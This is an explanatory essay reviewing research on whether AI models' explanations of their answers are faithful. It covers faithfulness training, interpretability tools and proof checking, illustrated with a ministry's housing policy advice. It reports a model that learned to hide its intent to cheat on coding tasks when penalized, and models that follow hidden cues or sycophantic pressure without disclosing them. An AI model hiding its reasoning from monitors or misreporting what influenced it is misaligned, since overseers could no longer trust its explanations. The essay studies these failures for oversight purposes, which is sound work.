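Training can also target what matters to the official, that the model mentions the promise if and only if it changed the advice. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) asked a model a question with a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, and asked it again without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the first version and predicted the answer to the other. If the prediction didn't match the model's actual answer, the researchers had the model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and trained it on the rewritten text. They didn't try to stop the model from following cues.

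To score the result they used

G = √(TPR × (1 − FPR)).

TPR is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognizes from the reasoning, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A model scores zero if it never mentions cues or if it cites the cue as the reason for every answer.

On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected from 12 to 87 percent, while false attributions stayed below 3 percent. In a separate example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

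The improvement extended to cues and datasets that weren't part of the training. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 percent on cues that favour an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent on cues that argue against one. This difference could easily affect the ministry, because a model trained this way might well disclose that the minister had promised a higher ceiling, yet fail to mention that a warning from the finance ministry had led it to reject an even higher one.

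Gains were much smaller, about 2 points at best, for ordinary changes to the question, such as asking about a different case or reversing what it asks. Training on planted cues didn't help with these changes, or vice versa. So a model that has learned to report when a cue swayed its answer hasn't necessarily learned to explain its reasoning in general.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested whether models that can recognize what changed their answers also mention it in their explanations. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's view of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. They first trained models to answer yes or no when asked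 whether the insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between the models' replies and the actual effect rose from about zero to 0.54 for a Llama model and from 0.11 to 0.55 for a Qwen model. But when the same models explained their answers, they still didn't mention the influential words.

This supports the possibility that a model can have information about what influenced it and leave that information out of its explanation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it mentioned an influential insertion or left out an irrelevant one. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The researchers also report high scores for biased hints, 0.664 and 0.607, but they give the same two scores for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error.

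Training on one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on biased hints, while Qwen showed no such effect. Training on hints didn't help either model with words. A model that learns to disclose the kinds of influence it saw in training may still fail to disclose others.

### When training spoils the evidence

The training described so far rewards models for disclosing what influenced their answers. Developers also train models to behave well, and if that training also shapes the explanations, it can make models less likely to disclose those influences.

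In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. Someone who read only its reasoning would have thought the penalty had stopped the cheating.

A model can learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts, while still taking them, without any scheming. Suppose it sometimes mentions the shortcut it took and sometimes doesn't. If training penalizes the mention, the model will more often take the shortcut without mentioning it, because that earns the same reward for the answer and avoids the penalty.

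The same thing could reverse Hase and Potts's result. Their model's reasoning mentions that it deferred to the user because mentioning this is not penalized. If a developer later penalizes answers whose reasoning mentions deference, the model can avoid the penalty by deferring less or by leaving the deference out of its reasoning. The developer would have to compare the model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt to find out which had happened.

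A reward for faithfulness encourages disclosure, but it can also mislead, because the score can rise without the explanations getting better. Hase and Potts tested ordinary changes to the question on four datasets. In two of them, predictions improved about as much for a simulator that never saw the reasoning as for one that did. The improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from the explanations.

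Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers, and they did not update this record as the model changed. If "secretly" had changed the answer at the start but no longer did, the training still rewarded the model for mentioning it. They warn that part of the measured gain may therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old record. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model reported no influence, which avoids wrong mentions but gives readers less to check.

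The method used to judge explanations is another weak point. Cheah and colleagues detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, and Hase and Potts used another language model as the judge. During training, a model has thousands of chances to find wording that satisfies a particular judge, whether or not that wording would help anyone else.

A score that has been used as a training reward is therefore no longer good evidence of faithfulness. A separate test should use fresh answers from the trained model, kinds of influence that the training didn't include, and a different judge. Some of the studies did part of this, which is how Hase and Potts found the weakness with cues that argue against an answer, a weakness they would have missed if they had looked only at their training score.

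If the ministry's supplier says it has trained its model to explain itself faithfully, the ministry should ask which influences the training covered. It should then test other influences, such as the finance ministry's warning, on its own questions. The ministry would be wise to keep those tests private, because the supplier could train the model on any it knew about.

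## What does evidence from inside the model add?

Most of the tests so far change what a model reads and then look at its answer. They can show that the housing advice depends on the minister's promise, but they can't confirm a statement about how the model reached that advice, such as "I weighed tenants against first-time buyers". They also struggle when either of two influences would have been enough to produce the answer, because removing only one changes nothing. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it computes, can examine and alter that process directly.

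### Changing one thing inside the model

Suppose someone claims that a model answered Y because it had internally represented X. A tester can run the same prompt again, find the activations that represent X and replace them with activations that represent something else. The prompt, the weights and the other activations at that point stay the same, but later activations can change in response. If the claim is right, the answer should change in a way the tester can predict.

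*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers replaced the activations for Texas with a pattern for California, which they had found by giving the model the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had relied on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

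Finding the activations for Texas is hard because single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, which they call a replacement model, to imitate parts of the original. It has 30 million "features", each active on only a few inputs, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and run the intervention in the original. They choose their labels before measuring the results so that they can't fit the labels to the results.

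The graph for Dallas contained both the route through Texas and a more direct shortcut. Showing multiple routes is useful when two influences are each sufficient, because a good graph of the housing advice could show that both rents and the minister's promise influenced it.

An intervention can support a model's stated reasons as well as undermine them. In another test, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered, and they drove the answer as the explanation implied. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite,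 which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known result from this work pointed in the opposite direction. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Its attribution graph shows two parallel paths that together produce this answer. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the final digits, retrieving the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

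When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The arithmetic in the reply is correct and the conclusion follows from it, but the reply is partly wrong about how the model got the answer. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it used a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

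A prediction test would probably have missed this, because carrying also gives 95, and an observer who believed the explanation would correctly predict every other sum that the model gets right. To show that the final-digit features matter, the researchers looked at a citation in which the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, and the same features for 6 and 9 helped to produce that answer. When the researchers swapped them for the features that add two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998.

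Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed. The mismatch occurred even though the sum was very easy and no one had given the model an incentive to hide anything.

A false account of a sum does no harm, because the official can check the result with a calculator. The official can't yet check the forecast of 40,000 new claims, only the method the model gives for it. If the model writes that it multiplied the number of newly eligible households by the usual share who claim, but it actually recalled a figure from a similar reform elsewhere, the official would be checking a method the model never used.

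### Testing the concepts that an explanation names

Tracing a graph by hand takes a lot of work for every prompt. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, partly automate the comparison between a self-explanation and the computation it describes. A second language model extracts the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons. The researchers then go back to the activations from which the model produced its answer and find out whether each concept mattered there. The score is

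F = (named concepts that mattered) / (all named concepts).

An explanation that cites rents, evictions and the budget reserve would score two thirds if only rents and evictions mattered.

The researchers' test of what "mattered" depends on the task. Some of their questions need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. Here, the concept to look for is the link between the steps, Ingmar Bergman. The researchers use a tool that has a model put its own activations into words, and they count an explanation as faithful if the link it names appears where models usually work out the first step. When Gemma-2-27B answered correctly, 68.8 percent of its explanations passed, compared with 48.4 percent for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Across four models, the right link appeared in only 48 to 65 percent of correctly answered cases. In the rest, the model may have gone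 straight from the film to the country, or the tool may have missed the name.

Finding Bergman in the activations shows that the model had the name available, which is weaker than showing that it used it. For classifying news articles and legal provisions, Bhan and colleagues therefore intervene. As in concept injection, they compute a pattern c that stands for the concept, here by comparing texts with and without it. They then replace the model's activation h with

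h − λc,

raise λ from 0 to 1, and measure how the probability of the model's answer responds. A concept counts if the effect is statistically significant. (Taken literally, their formula counts only concepts whose removal makes the answer *more* likely, which is presumably a slip in the sign.)

The scores vary widely between models. For correct answers about legal provisions, the average was 94.8 percent for Mistral-7B and 53.0 percent for Gemma-2-27B, although Gemma is nearly four times as large. On news articles, Gemma-2-9B scored 96.0 percent and Gemma-2-27B scored 74.0 percent. Bhan and colleagues also tried to repair unfaithful explanations of the two-step questions by shifting the model's activations towards a pattern typical of faithful ones. This worked for roughly one in ten.

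The score covers only the concepts that the explanation names, which is a serious gap for the official's purposes. If both rents and the promise drove the advice, an explanation that mentioned only rents would score 100 percent. A tester could add the promise to the list, but would have to think of it first and then collect labelled texts to compute its direction.

### Weak points of the internal evidence

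The Dallas experiment is among the best evidence of this kind, but it relies on a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explains that this model substitutes more readable components for parts of the original, and that the substitutes are only approximate. On each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference, but no one can interpret those nodes. The researchers also leave unchanged the attention mechanism, which moves information from one token to another, so a graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt and ignored another.

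Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that two quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a replacement model that matches the original's outputs may still work differently inside. Running the intervention in the original model reduces this problem, because a misleading graph will tend to predict effects that don't appear. Some doubt remains because the features that the researchers switch on and off still come from the replacement model.

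Coverage is a bigger limitation in practice. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes, which are the examples they published, capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also explains a single output token, while a recommendation has hundreds. If a graph of the housing advice didn't contain the minister's promise, that would be weak evidence that the promise had no influence.

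A person or a language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. According to Šekrst and Geld, the usual check on a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active, but a label can pass this check by describing something that merely accompanies the real trigger. A feature labeled "rising rents" might respond to any percentage in a text about housing. Suppressing it could change the advice, and the official would then wrongly conclude that the advice depended on rising rents, even though the experiment itself was sound.

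Most ministries couldn't run these experiments, because they use their model through a supplier's website or programming interface, and the companies with the strongest models don't release the weights. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude because they worked at Anthropic. If a supplier tells the ministry that interventions have confirmed its model's explanations, the ministry must take its word for it unless an outside evaluator with access to the weights repeats the work. A ministry could run the experiments itself on an open model, but it would still need people who know how.

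### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers would much rather read a sentence than sort through thousands of features. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to get one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that learn together:

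1. The target, the model under study, reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description, z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer from which h came, reads only z and produces ĥ, its estimate of h.
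4. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this loss and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it low.

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with that of a system which ignores the description and always guesses the average activation. If L is the NLA's average loss and V is the average loss of that system, the fraction of variance explained is

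FVE = 1 − L / V.

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description did not help. For example, if V = 0.50 and L = 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to each token, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training in the NLAs for three Claude models.

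In the introductory NLA example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break, before the second line starts, already mentions a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. This steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some of the lines were strange, such as one about a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

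That is decent evidence for a plan, given that the researchers changed one token at one layer. But it supports only the part of the description that they edited. The same descriptions also contained invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that one of them quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

Another experiment comes close to the minister's promise. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often.

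Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the steering may simply have conveyed that even numbers are bad, much as a sentence in the prompt would. It therefore doesn't show whether the original activation was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. For an official, this dispute matters less than the fact that the descriptions pointed to an influence the model's own text had left out.

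Researchers use NLAs mostly to get leads. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating them as native Russian speakers. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. In a contest that Anthropic set up, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor usually failed, but it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

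### When reconstruction improves and the text gets worse

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into assertions and compare them with the text the target model had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76.3 and 92.6 percent of the assertions.

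One source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description, from an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly conveyed that someone's real name differs from his stage name, but the other details were made up.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three models to see how this develops. As the FVE rose, so did an index of unsupported assertions and writing faults, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. But the descriptions also became more informative. Another model that read only the description could answer more questions about the original text, including ones that depended on who had done what to whom. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the researchers counted.

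These figures measure whether the source text supports an NLA's claims, not whether the claims describe the model's computation accurately. A claim can be accurate without support in the text. The steering experiment suggests that "The model plans to rhyme with *rabbit*" is right, even though the prompt contains no rabbit. A claim can also have full support and be no use as an explanation, as "The text concerns housing policy" would explain nothing about the advice. The figures therefore don't show that three quarters of what an NLA reports about a model's workings is false. That rate is unknown, because there are no known correct answers to check the reports against. The figures are still a bad sign, since a method that makes up a man's surname when anyone can check the text deserves little trust on claims that no one can check.

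According to Šekrst and Geld, good reconstruction doesn't ensure that the sentences are accurate, because the reconstructor only needs to identify the activation, and a text can do that without describing it. Similarly, the number on a cloakroom ticket is enough to get the right coat back without describing the coat.

Suppose a verbalizer writes "this note is about a minister" for every note about rents, and "this note is about rents" for every note about a minister. All its descriptions are false, but a reconstructor trained on them will learn the code and recover the activations perfectly. The warm start on real summaries makes such a complete reversal unlikely, but milder versions are still quite possible, in which a wrong name of roughly the right kind helps the reconstructor more than no name. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which NLAs with different warm starts reached similar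 reconstruction accuracy even though their descriptions differed in plausibility.

The loss also applies to the description as a whole, so a description with a few accurate phrases can score well even if it includes several false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, and they consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. They trust broad themes more than details, and they put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, accordingly judges faithfulness by whether each claim is true of the activation. A claim can meet that test and still not be true of what the model goes on to do with the activation.

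Reconstruction can fail to reward true information, too. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that amounts to "left or right" rules out half of them. But the reconstructor must commit to a single guess, and left and right cancel out. For activations of length 1, its lowest possible average loss is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the description z leaves open. Here that average is zero both with and without the description, so the loss is 2 either way and the verbalizer earns nothing for being informative.

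The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be "up" or "right", a description that excludes "up" now helps the reconstructor. The table shows the share of assertions that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | NLA released by Anthropic | Standard NLA trained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
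|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |

The improvement is real and costs little of the useful information, but even the best figure means that three assertions in five lack support.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had a language model reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalize those that were verifiably false. The claims became substantially more accurate. Earlier, when they applied the same reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them less likely to be wrong.

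### Do the descriptions identify causes?

These tools could describe the model's internal state accurately in every detail and still not indicate which part of that state produced the answer. This may be a bigger problem for the official than invented details.

There is good evidence that NLAs can reveal information that a model doesn't otherwise report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

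They then tested whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what caused a mistake. They showed the model 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake, and had another language model try to tell from the NLA's description whether it had. Scores rose early in training, but neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised them further. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, a better verbalizer won't help, and the only way to find out what caused a mistake is to change something and check whether the model still makes it.

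Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with ordinary user requests. They gave an automated predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with an NLA, or with either of two other tools for reading activations, than with the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing the edit would remove and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

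The researchers didn't allow the predictor to intervene on the model, since that would have revealed the answer. So their result doesn't count against experiments like the Texas swap, but it does suggest that reading activations is a poor substitute for them. An NLA description of the housing advice might well mention the minister's promise, but the promise was in the prompt, so the activations would probably contain some trace of it whether or not it affected the recommendation.

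### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It might help the official, who could ask it directly whether the promise had influenced the advice.

However, an oracle can often answer without using any information about the computation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle infers roughly what the prompt contained from the activations and bases its answer on that. With the housing question, such an oracle could recover the promise, infer that ministers' promises tend to matter and answer "yes", a guess that any reader of the prompt could have made. The paper also reports invented details and vague answers, and its improved training reduces both without eliminating them.

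The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the inversion explicit by first reconstructing the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A user can read the reconstruction and see whether an error arose there or in the answering. This makes the tool easier to check, but it recovers the text that the model read, which the official already has.

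To rule out text inversion, researchers often test oracles on a secret word. They train a model to give hints about a word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle to name the word from the model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle got much worse at this if it had trained on activations from a model with the same secret, though they had expected it to improve. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 percent for those trained on a model with the same secret.

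A simple classifier could still find the word inside the oracle. The oracle had apparently learned to treat a concept that was always present as background and leave it out of its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only five words and one small model, and the effect was weaker when the models had learned to refuse all questions about the secret. But a supplier might well train an oracle on activations from its own product, and that oracle could learn to ignore a tendency present in all of the product's answers, such as favouring whatever the government has promised.

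An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help sort good answers from bad ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method of measuring confidence. When prompted to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave "100" almost every time, although only 22 percent of its answers were right. For another model's oracle, average confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

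Other measures of confidence worked much better. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times, the share of samples that agreed was a fairly reliable guide to whether the answer was right. Bauer and colleagues found the same with ten samples. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight agreed raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but meant discarding four fifths of the questions. The best method was to give the oracle the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. The more confident half of its answers was then right at least nine times out of ten on every model.

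These methods would be harder to use on the housing advice. Comparing probabilities requires a complete list of candidates, which the official doesn't have. Checking whether samples agree doesn't require a list, but it can't reveal something the oracle has learned to leave out, because the oracle may omit it 20 times in a row. No one has shown that an oracle that reliably names a secret word would be as reliable about the reasons for a recommendation.

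The ministry could still ask its supplier to run an oracle or an NLA on the housing question and report every influence that comes up more than once. The ministry can then follow up each of these leads without access to the weights, using the same repeated tests it should run on the promise anyway.

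## How does a symbolic derivation differ from a written justification?

The official can use descriptions of activations as leads, but testing each one takes many runs of the model. For some conclusions, a model can instead supply a text that anyone can check without running the model. It can do this when the question is whether a particular tenant qualifies for the housing allowance under the existing rules, but not when the question is whether the government should change those rules.

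A symbolic derivation is a sequence of steps in a formal language, each permitted by a stated rule, that a program can check. Language models can write both derivations and prose justifications, but a reader has to take much less on trust with a derivation.

### What a proof checker does

A formal language has a fixed vocabulary and grammar, so a program can identify the form of every statement in it. It also has a short list of inference rules. The most familiar, modus ponens, lets anyone who has written "A" and "if A then B" write "B".

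A proof checker reads a derivation line by line. Each line must be a declared premise or follow from earlier lines by the rule it cites. For modus ponens, the checker compares the symbols in the new line with those in the two earlier lines cited. One of the earlier lines must have the form "if ... then ...". The part after "if" must be identical to the other earlier line, and the part after "then" must be identical to the new line. If any line fails, the checker rejects the derivation.

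Finding a proof can take years, but a checker only has to verify it. The check doesn't depend on what "A" means or who the author is, so the same file gets the same verdict whether a mathematician, a language model or a lobbyist wrote it. When OpenAI published its proof that a fluid which starts out smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, it included a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify that version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

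The verdict depends on the checker. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. But the part of Lean that decides whether a proof passes is fairly small, people can inspect it, and a separately written checker can check the same proof. Relying on that part of Lean takes much less trust than relying on whoever wrote the proof.

### Ana's application

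Suppose a tenant called Ana applies for the allowance, and the regulation contains two rules:

- Rule 1: A tenant whose income is below 30,000 euros is eligible.
- Rule 2: An eligible person whose lease is registered receives the allowance.

The ministry's file shows that Ana is a tenant, her income is 27,500 euros, and her lease is registered. The derivation takes six lines.

| Line | Statement | Grounds |
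|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant(Ana) | fact |
| 2 | Income(Ana) = 27,500 | fact |
| 3 | Registered(Ana) | fact |
| 4 | Income(Ana) < 30,000 | line 2 and arithmetic |
| 5 | Eligible(Ana) | rule 1 with lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Receives(Ana) | rule 2 with lines 3 and 5 |

In symbols, rule 1 is ∀x (Tenant(x) ∧ Income(x) < 30,000 → Eligible(x)), which means that any tenant with an income below 30,000 is eligible. To check line 5, the program puts "Ana" in place of x and confirms that both conditions appear on earlier lines.

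A language model might write, "Ana rents her home and earns 27,500 euros a year, comfortably below the ceiling of 30,000. She therefore meets the conditions of the scheme and will receive the allowance." Most readers would accept this justification, and its conclusion is true. But when translated into the formal language, it contains lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 and then jumps to line 6. Rule 2 has two conditions, and the text supplies only one. The checker rejects line 6 and can report that Registered(Ana) is missing.

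The rejection is justified even though Ana's lease is registered. Suppose another tenant, Bruno, has the same income but an unregistered lease. The same paragraph with his name in it would be just as fluent, but its conclusion would be false. A reader of the prose has to notice that the lease condition is missing, whereas a checker can't apply rule 2 without looking for both conditions. A rejection means only that the text hasn't established its conclusion, which may still be true, as it is in Ana's case.

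### What acceptance guarantees

If the checker accepts a derivation, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, so it must be true if they all are. Later discoveries can't change this, and they can undermine Ana's derivation only by showing that one of its premises is false. The four reasons for a higher ceiling, by contrast, can all be true and still stop being a good case when someone discovers that landlords would keep the money.

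The premises may well be false, though. If Ana really earns 32,000 euros, her derivation is still valid, but she isn't entitled to anything. The checker also can't verify that the symbolic version of rule 1 matches the regulation parliament passed.

Acceptance of a derivation also does not show how the model reached its answer. A model could decide on a ceiling of 36,000 euros because of the minister's promise and only then look for premises. It could choose "If rents have risen by some percentage, the ceiling should rise by the same percentage", which, together with the figure of 20 percent, yields 36,000 in a few valid steps. To learn which consideration produced the advice, the ministry would still need to change the inputs or have someone intervene on the model's activations.

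A valid derivation can also be less useful to the person it concerns than it looks. It needs only one sufficient reason for a refusal, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that an applicant who fixes that problem may be refused again on other grounds.

When a model writes the premises as well as the proof, someone has to read the premises skeptically. If a file defined "eligible" to include everyone, the proof of Ana's eligibility would pass without showing that she met the actual criteria. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically. One such case is the set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code.

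Three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with formal proofs catching such errors, but it's weak evidence. If the code made no difference, all three retracted papers would lack it by chance about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17).

### From the regulation to the formula

Formalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language, carries most of the remaining risk. Ana's derivation treats "income" as a single number, but a real regulation might mean income before or after tax, last year's or this year's, hers alone or her household's. The formula can encode only one reading, and the checker will use whichever one it is given.

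The system in *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a medical text which says that a bacterial infection "tends to" raise the white-blood-cell count, that patients with a high count "often" have a fever, and that infection with fever "typically" requires antibiotics. The formulas omit all three qualifiers, so they imply that every infected patient needs antibiotics. The paper doesn't present this as a problem, but if each link held four times in five, independently of the others, only about half of infected patients would go through the whole sequence (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

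The system then adds a formula which states that infection, high count, fever and the need for antibiotics can't all occur together. Nothing in the medical text implies this. The formula completes a contradiction that the system builds from whatever conditions it receives. The logic is valid, but a language model then presents the contradiction in fluent prose as a finding about medicine, saying that it "exposes tension between the automatic treatment rule and its upstream causal assumptions".

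Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, argue that using language models to translate specifications is paradoxical. A complete and unambiguous specification doesn't need a language model, because existing software can translate it. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against. They are writing about computer security rules, but most regulations are ambiguous too.

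I think the argument rules out little beyond fully automatic verification. A lawyer can read a formula for rule 1, see that it uses income before tax, and object. The ministry can also test the formula on old applications whose answers it knows. Neither check proves that the formula captures the regulation, but either could reveal that it doesn't. Writing the rule in symbols at least forces someone to choose a reading, which others can then dispute.

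### Calculating tax with a logic program

Several groups have built systems in which a language model does the translating and a conventional program does the reasoning. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented tax cases. The cases apply nine sections of the US tax code, edited by the test's creators to remove ambiguities.

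In the simplest version, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both into Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter derives answers to queries from stated rules and facts. In the third, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar translated cases as examples. An answer counted as right if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. If the program didn't run properly within ten seconds, the system abstained.

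| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model calculates | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Model calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Model translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Model calculates | 76 | 24 | 0 |
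| GPT-5 | Model translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Model translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |

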